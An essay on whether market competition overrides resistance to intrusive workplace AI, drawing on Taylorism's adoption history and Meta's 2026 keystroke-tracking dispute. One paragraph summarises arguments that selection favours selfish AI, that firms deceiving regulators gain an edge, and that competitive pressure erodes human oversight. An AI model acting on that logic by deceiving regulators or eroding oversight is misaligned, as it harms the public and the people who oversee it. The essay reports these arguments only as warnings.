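# Does Competition Override Resistance to Intrusive Workplace AI? Forecasting from the History of Taylorism

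## The claim that competition beats objections, and what Taylorism was

Taylorism, or scientific management, is a system of factory management that the American engineer Frederick W. Taylor developed in Pennsylvania steel plants from the 1880s. Managers plan the work centrally, time each task with a stopwatch, give workers exact instructions and pay them extra for finishing within the set time. Employers who adopted it after about 1900 faced strikes, union campaigns and eventually an act of Congress. Historians know how those disputes ended, so the record can serve as a test of a forecast people now make about artificial intelligence (AI). They predict that if software that watches, scores or directs workers makes firms more efficient, competition will spread it everywhere, even if workers and legislators object. When people dislike an efficient practice imposed on them, how often does their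 dislike change what happens?

A dispute at Meta is a present-day case. In April 2026 the company told its US employees that it would install software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI*). Meta would use the data to teach AI models how people use a computer, including dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The team in charge wrote in a memo that staff could help "simply by doing their daily work" (Ars Technica 2026, *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use*). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's head of technology, told employees that they could not opt out on a company laptop. In June, after more than 1,500 workers had signed a petition, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time (The Next Web, *Meta will let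 employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*).

On 22 June Meta halted the whole programme because sensitive employee data had become visible across the company, Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (2026). By then, employees feared that the software would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. The petition eventually passed 1,800 names. Meta described the programme as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

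This episode supports only limited conclusions. The petition won a half-hour pause, while a security failure stopped the programme. People who believe that competition always wins can expect the tracking to return, while those who doubt it can point out that Meta has offered to make it voluntary despite being in one of the most competitive industries in the world. Both views fit these events because neither includes a date or a description of what exactly would return.

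### The inevitability claim

The argument behind the forecast needs four premises.

1. **The practice cuts costs.** A firm that uses it gets more work done for the same money, after paying for the equipment, the supervisors and any extra wages.
2. **Rivals can adopt it.** No patent, secret or scarce skill keeps it in the hands of one firm.
3. **Non-adopters lose ground.** Customers and investors move to the cheaper firms, so that a firm which holds out must eventually copy them, shrink or close.
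4. **Objectors cannot stop it.** Workers, unions and legislators can neither raise the cost of the practice above its saving nor bind every rival to do without it.

Let *s* be the saving per unit of output from a practice, and *r* the cost per unit that objections add through strikes, resignations, legal fees and so on. An employer who considers only the firm's own finances adopts the practice when *s* is greater than *r*. Workers can resist by quietly holding back output, which reduces *s*, or by striking, which raises *r*. A law that covers the whole industry doesn't change *s*, but it removes the fear that a rival will gain the saving. When competition is weak, an employer with comfortable profits can also decline the practice even when *s* exceeds *r*.

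Taylor made this forecast about his own system. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he wrote that he was convinced its principles were "certain to come into general use" throughout the civilised world, "sooner or later". He expected the first companies to adopt the system to compete better because their costs would fall. Workers would resent losing their old methods and managers would resent their new duties, but the public, which wanted cheap goods, would eventually force the system on both. Taylor set no deadline, so there is no date on which anyone could call the forecast wrong, and modern versions often have the same defect.

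Taylor also supplied some of the best evidence against his forecast. In *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911), he conceded that in many if not most cases he could see no apparent relation between good shop management and a company's success. He estimated that several of the largest American industries were twenty to thirty years behind modern practice. These industries were keenly competitive, yet their dividends did not suffer because all the firms were equally bad. Competition of this kind hurts a lagging firm only once a rival has moved ahead, and it does not guarantee that one will.

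The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an early version of this argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that businesses, like organisms, are subject to selection, so companies will have to rely more and more on AI to stay competitive, and those that use it best will dominate their markets. He adds that a firm able to deceive regulators without getting caught has an edge over one that refuses on principle. His argument extends beyond the workplace, and his main worry is that selection will favour AI systems with selfish traits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, describes strong pressures to replace people with AI and reduce human oversight despite the potential harm. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the reasoning to governments and culture as well as firms, arguing that those who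 resist handing work to AI will tend to lose out to those who do not. All these writers are warning about the pressure and want it reduced, and Hendrycks proposes ways to do so. But they reason from a mechanism, which does not show how often objections fail.

The doubters attack different premises. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through consequential work only as fast as organisations and institutions can change, which they expect to take decades. Their disagreement is mostly about how soon the savings will arrive. Minotakis and Faras (2024), in *Nothing Is Inevitable But Class Struggle*, dispute the premise that objectors are powerless. Writing as Marxists, they complain that even critics of capitalism have accepted "AI as an inevitability" and now argue only over who gets the benefits.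 As an example they quote the labour journalist Hamilton Nolan, who expects unions to fail at keeping AI out of their industries but to succeed in spreading its gains. Their own evidence is a strike against algorithmic management (software that assigns, paces or rates workers) at Efood, a Greek food delivery platform. One such case is enough to refute the claim that competition always beats objections, but not to show whether forecasters should expect the same result one time in two or one time in fifty.

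The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a way to reconcile some of this in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He defended the idea that economic and military competition pushes societies along fairly fixed paths, but argued that how far this holds depends on the scale of analysis. The path may look fixed over a century and across a continent, but the choices of particular people can matter a great deal inside one plant over five years. Workers, unions and legislators usually care about the smaller scale, and most forecasts about a named technology in a named industry are made at that scale.

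### The parts of Taylor's system

The word "Taylorism" covers several practices that employers could adopt separately, and they did not all provoke the same objections.

Taylor began with the problem that managers knew far less about the work than the people doing it. In a plant of 500 to 1,000 workers he would find twenty to thirty trades, each passing on its methods by word of mouth. At the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, where he became foreman in the early 1880s, he judged that his men's combined knowledge and skill was at least ten times his own. His remedy was **central planning**. Managers were to collect what the workers knew and reduce it to rules and formulas, which a planning department would use to lay out each worker's task at least a day ahead. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," he wrote. At Bethlehem Steel, planners ran a machine shop more than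 a quarter of a mile long from a single room.

Planning work from an office requires that a job take the same time whoever does it, so the system also called for **standard tools** and methods. Taylor believed that each element of each trade had one method and one implement that were quicker and better than the rest. Managers were to find them, make them the standard, and keep them until somebody proved another better. A worker could earn a cash premium by proposing an improvement, but could no longer use whatever tool he preferred.

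The standard method came out of **time study**, which Taylor called the most important element of the system. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Find ten or fifteen people who are especially skilful at the job, preferably in different plants.
2. Break the job into elementary movements and note the tools that each person uses.
3. Time every movement with a stopwatch and pick the quickest way of doing each.
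4. Strike out the false, slow and useless movements.
5. Join what remains into one series, which becomes the standard.

To set a time for the whole job, the observer adds up the times of the elements, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and makes an allowance *P* for rest and unavoidable delay:

*T* = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ) × (1 + *P*)

The arithmetic is simple, but somebody has to judge which workers to time and how much rest to allow. In Taylor's example of digging earth with wheelbarrows, rest and delay came to about 27 per cent, a figure he took from one set of observations and offered only as an illustration. Taylor thought science would settle what counts as a fair day's work and end the haggling over it. The philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel, whom Minotakis and Faras cite, thought the same calculation let managers produce a "fictitious norm" without consulting the workers.

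Workers received the result on an instruction card. A metalworker's card listed the drawing to follow, the tools, the starting point and depth of each cut, the machine speed, the time allowed and the rate of pay. At Midvale, Taylor divided the turning of steel tyres for railway wheels into many short operations, each with its own time and price. He reported that output rose by at least a third with the same men, methods and machines.

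The card also included the **incentive wage**. A worker who did the task properly within the time received 30 to 100 per cent above the ordinary rate, depending on the kind of work, and one who missed it lost the bonus. Taylor's most famous example is a labourer he called Schmidt, who loaded pig iron at Bethlehem. The gang averaged 12½ tons a day per man, and Taylor set the task at 47. A man with a watch stood over Schmidt and told him when to lift, walk and sit down. Schmidt's pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day, about 60 per cent, for nearly four times the work. Historians have questioned Taylor's account, but it shows how he meant to divide the gain. He thought most of it should go to consumers through lower prices.

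Finally, Taylor replaced the single foreman with eight **specialist foremen**. Four worked on the shop floor and dealt with setting up jobs, machine speed, quality and repairs. Four worked from the planning room and handled the order of work, instruction cards, time and costs, and discipline. The disciplinarian kept a complete record of each man's "virtues and defects" and had a say in his wages.

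Few plants looked like this. Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, examined how firms put the system into practice and found only a superficial resemblance to what Taylor and his followers described. A forecaster therefore learns little from hearing that a firm "adopted Taylorism", and needs to know which parts it adopted, in particular whether it timed workers with a stopwatch.

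### Why the stopwatch gave offence

Taylor advised managers to begin with changes such as standard tools and better-kept storerooms, because these seldom threatened anyone. But by his own account, workers had good grounds to dislike time study.

The first was money. Under ordinary piece work, employers who learned that a job could be done faster tended to cut the pay per piece. Workers protected themselves by hiding how fast they could work, and timing them with a stopwatch removed that protection. When friends at Midvale asked Taylor whether they should turn out more work, he told them that in their place he would fight it too, because they would be working harder for the same pay. His system promised a permanent pay increase, but workers had only the employer's word for it.

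Taylor's associate Sanford Thompson designed a "watch book", a case resembling a pocket notebook that concealed up to three stopwatches. The observer could work them with the fingers of one hand without the worker knowing. Taylor said he did not believe in spying and that it was generally best to time people openly, but he recommended the device for cases in which telling the worker "would only result in a row".

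Workers also lost the right to use their own judgement. Taylor expected them to see "red tape and impertinent interference" at first, and he quoted their complaint that they could not think or move without someone doing it for them. He advised managers never to describe a change as being on trial, since everyone had to understand that it would go ahead whether they liked it or not. According to American Heritage's *Frederick Winslow Taylor*, Taylor believed the full gains required workers to give up all claim to autonomy, and the stopwatch became the symbol of the whole system. Taylor boasted in 1911 that nobody working under his principles had ever struck, but in August of that year moulders at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out over a time study.

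Much of this resembles electronic monitoring at work, especially one of Taylor's cases. At a bicycle-ball factory in Fitchburg, Massachusetts, about 120 young women checked small steel balls for flaws. Under the new system, their supervisors seated them far apart to stop them talking, measured each woman's work every hour and told her whether she was keeping up. The foreman also slipped in batches with a known number of defects to catch careless or dishonest checking. Taylor reported that 35 women ended up doing the work of 120, more accurately, in a shorter day and for roughly double the pay. Part of the gain came from dismissing the slower workers.

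Similar practices are easy to find today. Bussewitz's *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) describes warehouse scanners that check whether workers inspect hundreds of items an hour, and a pharmacist whose managers tracked her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King has announced an AI chatbot in its staff's headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) covers a New Jersey lawsuit in which a remote worker alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions fired her after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day. Taylor's disciplinarian also has a modern equivalent. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit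 that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that AI lets employers build "dossiers" with which they can punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. Meta's plan to learn from its staff's keystrokes repeats Taylor's first step, the transfer of working knowledge from employees to the firm.

Some scholars of platform work dispute the parallel with Taylorism, arguing that factory concepts fit such work badly because people who pick up small online jobs choose their own tasks and hours. Monitoring software can also record things that a man with a stopwatch could not. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) reports from a Californian study that some products collect fingerprints, eye movements or voice characteristics, and that some keep tracking people outside working hours. Workplace AI most resembles Taylorism where software measures a person's work in fine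 detail, compares it with a standard and ties pay or discipline to the result.

### Five possible outcomes

Arguments about inevitability tend to treat adoption as a yes-or-no matter, which hides most of what resistance achieves. Five outcomes give a fuller account.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The employer does not adopt the practice. | A plant of 3,000 to 4,000 workers tried to rush in time study, met a series of strikes and went back to its old ways, by Taylor's account. |
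| Delayed | The employer adopts it later. | Machinists at Midvale held off the faster pace that Taylor demanded for about three years. |
| Narrowed | The employer adopts it without its most disputed part. | After Congress acted in 1915, army arsenals kept other parts of Taylor's system but gave up the stopwatch. |
| Bargained | The employer adopts it on jointly agreed terms. | Clothing manufacturers in Cleveland agreed with the garment workers' union in 1919 to set production standards together. |
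| Unchanged | The employer adopts it as first proposed. | Midvale introduced short, timed tasks for tyre turning in 1883 and still used them in full twenty years later, under new management. |

In its strict form, the inevitability claim implies that nearly all outcomes will be "unchanged", with some "delayed". Defenders often retreat to the looser claim that some version of the practice eventually arrives. That claim also allows for "narrowed" and "bargained" outcomes, and it is much less useful to a worker who wants to know whether there will be a camera on the desk.

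Each outcome also needs a date because it can change. In April 2026, Meta's tracking was heading for "unchanged". The half-hour pause introduced in June moved it slightly towards "narrowed", though recording remained compulsory the rest of the time. After the data leak, the tracking was blocked. If it returns in its original form, the outcome should be recorded as "delayed", and if it returns as a voluntary scheme, as "narrowed".

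## How widely Taylor's methods were adopted, 1901 to 1940

In 1901 Taylor left Bethlehem Steel and began to promote his system with his own time and money. Anyone forecasting that year how much of industry would use the system by 1940 would have had to define "use". Hardly any factory ever ran the whole system, but by 1928 more than half of the largest American companies paid an incentive wage, which was one of its parts.

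### Estimates from Taylor's lifetime

Taylor's system became famous well before it became common. In 1910 the railroads of the north-eastern United States asked the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated freight rates, for permission to raise them. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who opposed the increase, argued that better management would let the railroads both raise wages and cut costs. That October, he and a few engineers had met and chosen the name "scientific management" for Taylor's methods. One of his witnesses, the consultant Harrington Emerson, told the Commission that the railroads could save a million dollars a day. The press took up the story at once. Drury (1915), in *Scientific Management*, counted seven periodical articles on efficiency in 1909 and 59 in 1911. But the Commission remarked that the system was everywhere still at an experimental stage.

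Drury, who taught economics at Ohio State University, also collected the estimates then in circulation. The usual figure was 50,000 people working under the system. Its leaders thought they had reshaped less than a tenth of one per cent of the nation's industry. The two figures roughly agree only if "industry" meant the whole economy. Fifty thousand was about 0.13 per cent of the roughly 38 million Americans who had an occupation in 1910, but a little under one per cent of the seven million or so who worked in factories.

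Taylor gave a much higher number. In April 1914 he told the federal Commission on Industrial Relations that 150,000 to 200,000 people worked under his system, but he called this and all similar figures "pure guesses". He knew of perhaps 100 plants where the system was working and was sure there were others.

C. Bertrand Thompson, an instructor at Harvard, spent parts of three years visiting plants in twelve states for *Scientific Management in Practice* (1915). He claimed definite knowledge of 140 applications of scientific management. Of these, 120 were in factories, which he thought employed 43,000 people. The rest included five railroad and steamship operations, four city governments, a bank and a department store. He estimated that the transport companies employed 20,000 people and believed that bonus pay affected as many as 40,000 employees in all.

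Thompson's figures are the best from the period, but he was hardly neutral. Bedeian's *C. Bertrand Thompson and management consulting in Europe* describes him as a disciple of Taylor who was later among the first to take management consulting to Europe. The other estimates also came from people with a stake in the system's success.

Another weakness is that all the estimates included plants where the work was incomplete. Emerson told Drury that firms often gave him a limited sum and three or six months to do the best he could. He had never been able to install his methods as thoroughly as Taylor's associates had at the Tabor Manufacturing Company, a Philadelphia machine builder and the movement's showpiece. Drury concluded that "pure scientific management is extremely rare". But the estimates left out managers who had read Taylor's books and copied part of his system without hiring a consultant.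 Drury supposed that few important factories had entirely escaped the system's influence.

The count of Emerson's installations depends heavily on the definition used. Drury credited him with 200 by 1915, while Nelson (1992), in *A Mental Revolution*, estimates that Emerson and his staff had assisted perhaps 55 firms by about the time of Thompson's visits. Lists of industries are looser still. In 1912 a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers reported that some form of the new management had reached 52 industries. Thompson extended the list to 80 but removed sewing machines, brewing and beet sugar because consultants there had only given advice or written a report.

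### What Taylor's associates installed

The historian Daniel Nelson later gave a larger count, finding that Taylor's associates introduced scientific management in nearly 200 American businesses between 1901 and 1915. His two accounts differ on how many of these were factories. His 1992 essay gives 181 and calls this 80 per cent, which does not fit a total of nearly 200. Nelson (1995), in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940*, repeats only the 80 per cent, which implies about 160. The difference matters little for forecasting, since either figure is a tiny fraction of American factories.

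Nelson's total is no independent check on Thompson's, because he drew it from a book that Thompson published in 1917. What he added was evidence from company records and consultants' papers about the changes that took place inside the plants. By that evidence, the components of the system fared very differently:

- **Planning and scheduling** took up most of the consultants' time, together with tools, materials, machine operation and cost records. At the Franklin Automobile Company and several textile mills, they did almost nothing except improve schedules and the route that work took through the plant.
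- **Time study** never began in one-third of the factories, because the consultants' other changes had already caused so much controversy.
- **Instruction cards** for individual workers appeared in only a small minority of plants.
- **Specialist foremen** found few takers.

Nelson infers that at least half of the employees in these factories were onlookers whose own work did not change, though they may have had better tools, shorter waits for materials and a less powerful foreman. This is hard to reconcile with Thompson's belief that the bonus affected 40,000 of the 63,000 people in his factories and transport companies. Thompson had visited many of the plants, but Nelson had the records and no system to promote. If half of Thompson's 43,000 factory workers were onlookers, Taylor's associates had directly changed the work of only about 21,000 people in factories. Viewpoint Magazine's *Taylorism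 Between the Two Wars* (1983) puts strict Taylorism before the First World War at a few tens of thousands of American workers.

Even well-known installations were partial. At the Watertown Arsenal, Taylor's associate Carl Barth began work in June 1909, and workers earned the first bonus two years later. In May 1913 only 210 of about 600 employees spent any of their time on bonus jobs. The bonus covered 45 per cent of the work in the machine shop and as little as 5 per cent in some other departments. Several arsenals and navy yards borrowed individual techniques from Taylor, but Nelson (1974) found that only Watertown and the Mare Island shipyard in California attempted a thorough installation. Congress then stopped the use of the stopwatch and the bonus in government plants.

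A few private firms adopted Taylor's whole system. Link-Belt, which made conveying machinery in Philadelphia and employed 400 to 750 people there, installed it under Barth. After a merger in about 1906, Link-Belt took the system to a sister plant in Chicago, which progressed as far in one year as Philadelphia had in four. The firm then began installing it in Indianapolis. Experience evidently made the system much quicker to install, so its slow start elsewhere does not show that it could not be copied.

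The firms that hired Taylor's associates were also unusual. Only about a third produced in large volumes for mass markets. Many were plants that had to move a great deal of material between workstations, such as textile mills and railroad repair shops. Others were small firms whose owners already liked management reform and hoped for better relations with their workers. As a group, these firms were a poor sample for forecasting adoption across industry.

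### The parts that spread

By Taylor's death in 1915, he and his followers had lost control of who sold his methods, and consultants multiplied. Taylor had insisted that a proper reorganisation took three or four years, but few of his successors dared to ask a client for that much time. They needed quick savings to justify their fees, so they sold a smaller version of his system, built around time study and an incentive wage, which together produced savings fastest.

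Emerson's firm had over 200 clients between 1907 and 1925. By the mid-1920s General Motors, Westinghouse, the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad and the Aluminum Company of America had all introduced his system. His staff could carry out a full reorganisation, but according to Nelson they worked mostly on time studies and incentive wages.

Charles Bedaux, a French immigrant who had learned time study while working as a clerk at a St Louis chemical company, reduced the package further. He measured all work in a unit he called the B. Each B stood for one minute, divided between effort and rest in a proportion that depended on how strenuous the job was. A normal worker was supposed to produce 60 Bs an hour, and Bedaux's engineers regarded 80 as achievable. Each B above 60 earned a bonus of one-sixtieth of the hourly wage. The worker received three-quarters of this bonus, and the rest went to supervisors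 and support staff. For a worker who produced *B* units in an hour, when *B* was above 60, hourly pay was therefore:

pay = base wage × [1 + 0.75 × (*B* − 60) / 60]

A worker who reached 80 Bs produced a third more than the norm and earned a quarter more pay. Bedaux raised the worker's share after unions attacked the plan. He asked clients for no major investment or reorganisation, and he promised to save them more than he charged.

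The Bedaux company's own figures, which Steven Kreis reproduces in a chapter of Nelson's 1992 volume, give its worldwide growth:

| Year | Bedaux engineers | Plants using the system | Plants installing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1925 | 19 | 70 | 15 |
| 1928 | 94 | 161 | 72 |
| 1930 | 176 | 399 | 81 |
| 1931 | 205 | 509 | 123 |

The number of plants using the Bedaux system rose sevenfold in the six years to 1931, and much of that growth came after the Depression had begun. Taylor's associates had needed fourteen years to reach fewer than 200 businesses. The comparison slightly overstates Bedaux's success, because his company did its own counting and could include plants where its engineers had worked in only one department. Kreis found that in Britain they rarely reorganised a whole plant.

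Incentive wages reached more companies than any consultant did. The National Industrial Conference Board, an employer-funded research body, surveyed American companies in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1928, when the idea was already well known, 6 per cent of the smallest companies, those with up to 50 employees, had incentive wage plans, compared with 56 per cent of those with more than 3,500. This difference matters for forecasting because large plants had expensive machinery to keep busy and could spread the cost of a time-study office over many workers.

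Not all of this was due to Taylor. Engineers were already publishing incentive schemes in the 1880s, and many employers had paid by the piece long before that. A firm could also pay a bonus on a standard that a foreman had guessed, without the stopwatch, planning room or instruction cards that Taylor required. The 56 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of large firms that had adopted Taylor's way of paying people, and a weak guide to how many had adopted the rest of his methods.

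There is less information on time study itself. In 1928 the Special Conference Committee, a group of large industrial companies, compared its members' practices and found wide differences. At Western Electric, a separate department decided on machinery and methods, and the time-study expert only set rates. Westinghouse gave its technicians both jobs. At most companies the expert could suggest a better method but had no authority to introduce it. Taylor wanted time study to find the one best way of working, but most large companies used it mainly to set rates. Du Pont, which abandoned its first efficiency department in 1914, had incentive plans in thirty plants by 1938, covering a quarter of its employees.

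Managers reorganised offices differently from factories. Clerical work depended on many people using small machines, so managers went straight to the individual employee, with time study and bonuses wherever the work was repetitive. Taylor's orthodox followers scorned this shortcut, but Nelson reports that it became standard in white-collar workplaces and aroused little controversy. Nobody counted how many clerks it affected. Estimates based only on factories therefore miss some of the closest supervision of the period.

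### Britain, France and Germany

In Europe, too, incentive wages came long before general adoption of Taylor's system. By 1914 nearly half of the engineering workers in Britain and France were on incentive pay. Around St Petersburg, at least sixteen of the largest plants had introduced "American" bonus plans by 1908.

Britain had no influential champion of Taylor before the First World War, and its engineering press either ignored or criticised him. Some employers who criticised him still used similar methods. The chocolate manufacturer Edward Cadbury wrote critically about Taylor while his company introduced many of the same practices. The Bedaux system, which arrived in 1926, became the most widely used form of scientific management in the country. The exact number of users is uncertain, since Kreis's table of new British clients by year adds up to 230 firms for 1926 to 1939, while his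 table by industry gives 178. British employers also came to avoid the Bedaux name, and the Bedaux company told its engineers not to mention it on assignment. Former staff founded rival consultancies or ran similar schemes inside firms such as Imperial Chemical Industries, so client lists understate how widely the method was used.

Taylor's methods met with more enthusiasm in France but were little used at first. According to Humphreys's *Taylorism in France, 1904-1920*, support before 1914 came from elite engineers and a few innovators. At the car maker Renault, an engineer introduced a planning department, time study and instruction cards in two shops in 1907, and output soon doubled. Louis Renault refused to extend the changes because of their cost, and when he brought in time study more widely a few years later, his workers struck. Adoption sped up during the First World War, when the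 army needed shells, vehicles and aircraft from a depleted workforce, and officials and engineers turned to Taylor's methods in the arsenals and navy yards. The historian Aimée Moutet, whose work Nelson summarises, concludes that scientific management made substantial inroads in French industry during those years.

After the war, Germans discussed scientific management far more than they used it, as Americans had after 1910. German publishers produced more than a thousand books and articles on the subject, but factories changed slowly. Hachtmann (1993) finds that the main elements of modern industrial work began to take shape in 1924 or 1925 but were confined to individual firms or narrow sectors of manufacturing until sometime between 1929 and 1933. Historians still disagree about how much German employers achieved in the 1920s.

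The best available numbers for direct comparison are Pierre Laloux's estimates of how many firms had bought Bedaux's services by 1937: 500 in the United States, 225 in Britain, 144 in France, 49 in Italy and 39 in the Netherlands. Britain had little more than a third of the American population but nearly half as many client firms, so American industry no longer had a clear lead in this part of the movement. The American figure may be too high, because a company publication of 1934 claimed just over 230 applications in the United States and Canada together, and that number would have had to double in three years. None of these sources gives a comparable figure for Germany.

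The Soviet case suggests that official support is weak evidence of adoption. Lenin's government backed scientific management from 1920, and by mid-1923 fifty-eight groups were researching it. But Walter Polakov, an American consultant who spent a year and a half in the country around 1930, reported that time and motion study was "a thing little known" there.

### Which version of "Taylorism won" the figures support

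Most of industry never adopted Taylor's full system. In 1915 perhaps 20,000 to 50,000 Americans worked directly under it, and later growth came mostly from consultants who sold a reduced version. Nelson concluded that few executives ever introduced all or most of the changes that Taylor and other industrial engineers recommended.

By 1928 most of the largest American companies paid incentive wages, but 44 per cent still had no incentive plan, more than a quarter of a century after Taylor began his campaign. By the 1930s managers generally assumed that a factory needed formal systems for planning and coordinating work. No one counted the people who worked under time study, the part of Taylor's methods that workers resented most. Emerson's and Bedaux's client lists show that it became ordinary in big manufacturing firms, but they don't show the share of workers nationally who were subject to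 it.

Among factories that Taylor's associates reorganised, "narrowed" describes the typical outcome better than "unchanged". Firms left out parts of the system for many reasons, including cost and convenience, so objections explain only some of the narrowing. The lists include only firms that hired a consultant, not employers who considered the system and turned it down, so nobody can calculate from these sources how often the outcome was "blocked".

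Despite these problems, it is clear enough that companies adopted parts of Taylor's system much more often than the whole. A forecaster in 1901 would have been about right to give a very large American company slightly better than even odds of paying incentive wages within a generation, but the same odds would have been much too high for a planning room, instruction cards and eight specialist foremen together.

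## How competition pushes firms to adopt, and how strongly

Most firms that used Taylor's methods before 1940 took a few parts and left the rest. If competition had determined which parts firms adopted, a firm that left out a profitable part should have lost customers to one that used it. Taylor saw that this often did not happen. He wrote in *Shop Management* that "for success no company need be better organized than its competitors", so the backward industries he described there could keep paying dividends.

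Taylor also described two rival chemical manufacturers whose owners despised each other. One owner had risen through the factory and made his chemicals more than 40 per cent more cheaply than the other. The second had risen through the office and made up the difference with higher quality and better buying and selling. Both firms stayed in business until they merged. Taylor listed location, finance, equipment and patents among the other factors, besides shop-floor costs, that affect a firm's survival. Judging how hard competition pushes a firm towards a disputed practice therefore requires estimating both how much the practice saves and how quickly that saving leads customers to switch firms.

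### What a firm saves by adopting

Take a firm that is considering time study with an incentive wage. Output per worker would rise by a fraction *g* and pay by a fraction *w*, so the wage cost of each unit would become (1 + *w*)/(1 + *g*) times what it was. If wages make up a share *L* of the total cost of a unit, and strikes, resignations and other conflict add a cost *c*, also measured as a share of unit cost, then:

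net saving = *L* × [1 − (1 + *w*)/(1 + *g*)] − *c*

Adoption is profitable when it saves more in labour costs than it adds in conflict costs. Suppose that labour makes up 30 per cent of unit cost, output per worker rises by 25 per cent and pay rises by 10 per cent. The wage cost of a unit falls to 1.10/1.25, or 88 per cent of its old level. That 12 per cent saving on labour cuts unit cost by 3.6 per cent. If conflict adds 4 per cent to unit cost, the firm loses money by adopting.

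Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on this result. The rows below keep labour at 30 per cent of cost and leave out conflict.

| Case | Output gain | Pay premium | Saving, as a share of unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 25% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Workers hold back part of the gain | 15% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Taylor's lowest premium, modest gain | 25% | 30% | −1.2% |
| Taylor's lowest premium, doubled output | 100% | 30% | 10.5% |

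Workers can remove nearly two-thirds of the employer's saving without a strike by quietly holding the gain in output to 15 per cent. The size of the wage premium matters as much. Taylor found by trial and error that men doing ordinary machine-shop work required about 30 per cent extra pay to work faster, and that most who were offered less preferred their old pace and wage. A 25 per cent rise in output does not cover that premium. His system depended on much larger gains, which he expected because he believed that a first-class man could usually do two to four times the work of an average one.

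The same arithmetic helps explain the Bedaux system. Workers and supervisory staff originally shared the whole bonus, so above the norm the employer's wage bill rose in step with output and labour cost per unit did not fall. The employer could save on wages only by raising the output of workers who had been producing less than the norm for the same basic wage. This may explain why unions complained of a speed-up even though the scheme offered a bonus.

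The formula also omits machinery. If equipment makes up another 20 per cent of unit cost and each machine also produces 25 per cent more, the firm saves a further 4 per cent. The total saving in the example is then 7.6 per cent, and a conflict cost of 4 per cent no longer cancels it.

Finally, *c* is a continuing cost. If a strike costs 4 per cent of one year's expenses and then ends, a firm saving 3.6 per cent a year recovers the money in about thirteen months. Such a strike may delay a profitable practice, but to block it on cost grounds alone, workers have to make it expensive year after year, or persuade the employer that they will.

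### How fast a cheaper firm takes the market

In competitive selection, an adopter uses its lower costs to cut prices, or its extra profit to expand. The speed of the process depends on how strongly customers and investment respond to a cost difference. Assume that an adopter's market share, divided by the share of the non-adopters, grows each year by twice its cost advantage *a*:

*R* after *t* years = *R* at the start × (1 + 2*a*)^*t*

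With the 3.6 per cent advantage, *R* grows by 7.2 per cent a year and doubles in about ten years. A firm that starts with 10 per cent of the market would hold about 18 per cent after ten years and 31 per cent after twenty. Its rivals' combined share would fall from 90 to 82 per cent over the first decade. If the market grew by 1 per cent a year, their sales would not fall, so their managers might see little reason to fight their workers over stopwatch timing.

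A single holdout fares much worse. If everyone else adopts, a firm with 10 per cent of the market drops to about 5 per cent in ten years. It may start to lose money sooner than that. If the adopters pass on the whole saving and prices fall by 3.6 per cent, a firm that had been earning 3 per cent on its sales makes a loss. The pressure to adopt therefore grows as others adopt, so an industry can resist a practice for a long time and then adopt it quickly.

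The multiplier of two is an assumption. With a multiplier of one, doubling takes almost twenty years, and with five it takes about four. The market-share calculation also applies only to firms that wait until they lose customers before adopting. Managers who read about a rival or fear it can copy it much sooner, but the cost condition doesn't require them to.

### Gaps between rival plants

Plants making the same product differ widely in productivity, which they would not if selection were fast. Syverson's (2010) review, *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured labour, equipment and materials. Research on China and India found average ratios above five to one.

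These productivity gaps last, though individual plants change position. A plant that is 10 per cent more productive than expected one year is likely to be 6 to 8 per cent above expectation the next. The spread stays wide because new leads and lags keep appearing. In nearly every country, period and industry that economists have studied, more productive businesses are more likely to survive. But a 3.6 per cent saving is small beside a spread of 92 per cent, so a firm that refuses time study may survive because it is better at something else, like Taylor's chemical salesman.

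In Syverson's simple model of how such differences can last, a firm stays in business if its productivity is above the cutoff at which it just covers its costs. The best firms cannot take the whole market, because expansion raises their costs or because some customers prefer other firms' products. Firms well behind them can therefore survive. Taylor's remark about matching one's competitors fits this model, since a firm has to adopt a practice only when enough rivals have adopted it to raise the cutoff above the firm's own productivity.

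Firms in more competitive markets scored higher for management in a survey by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, which Syverson describes. Interviewers scored more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, including monitoring, targets and incentives. Ranking three-quarters of the way up the management scores, rather than a quarter, was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 per cent higher productivity. That accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the gap between firms at the same two points in the productivity ranking. The survey shows a correlation, and the scores cover management as a whole, so they can't isolate the effect of the practices that workers dislike.

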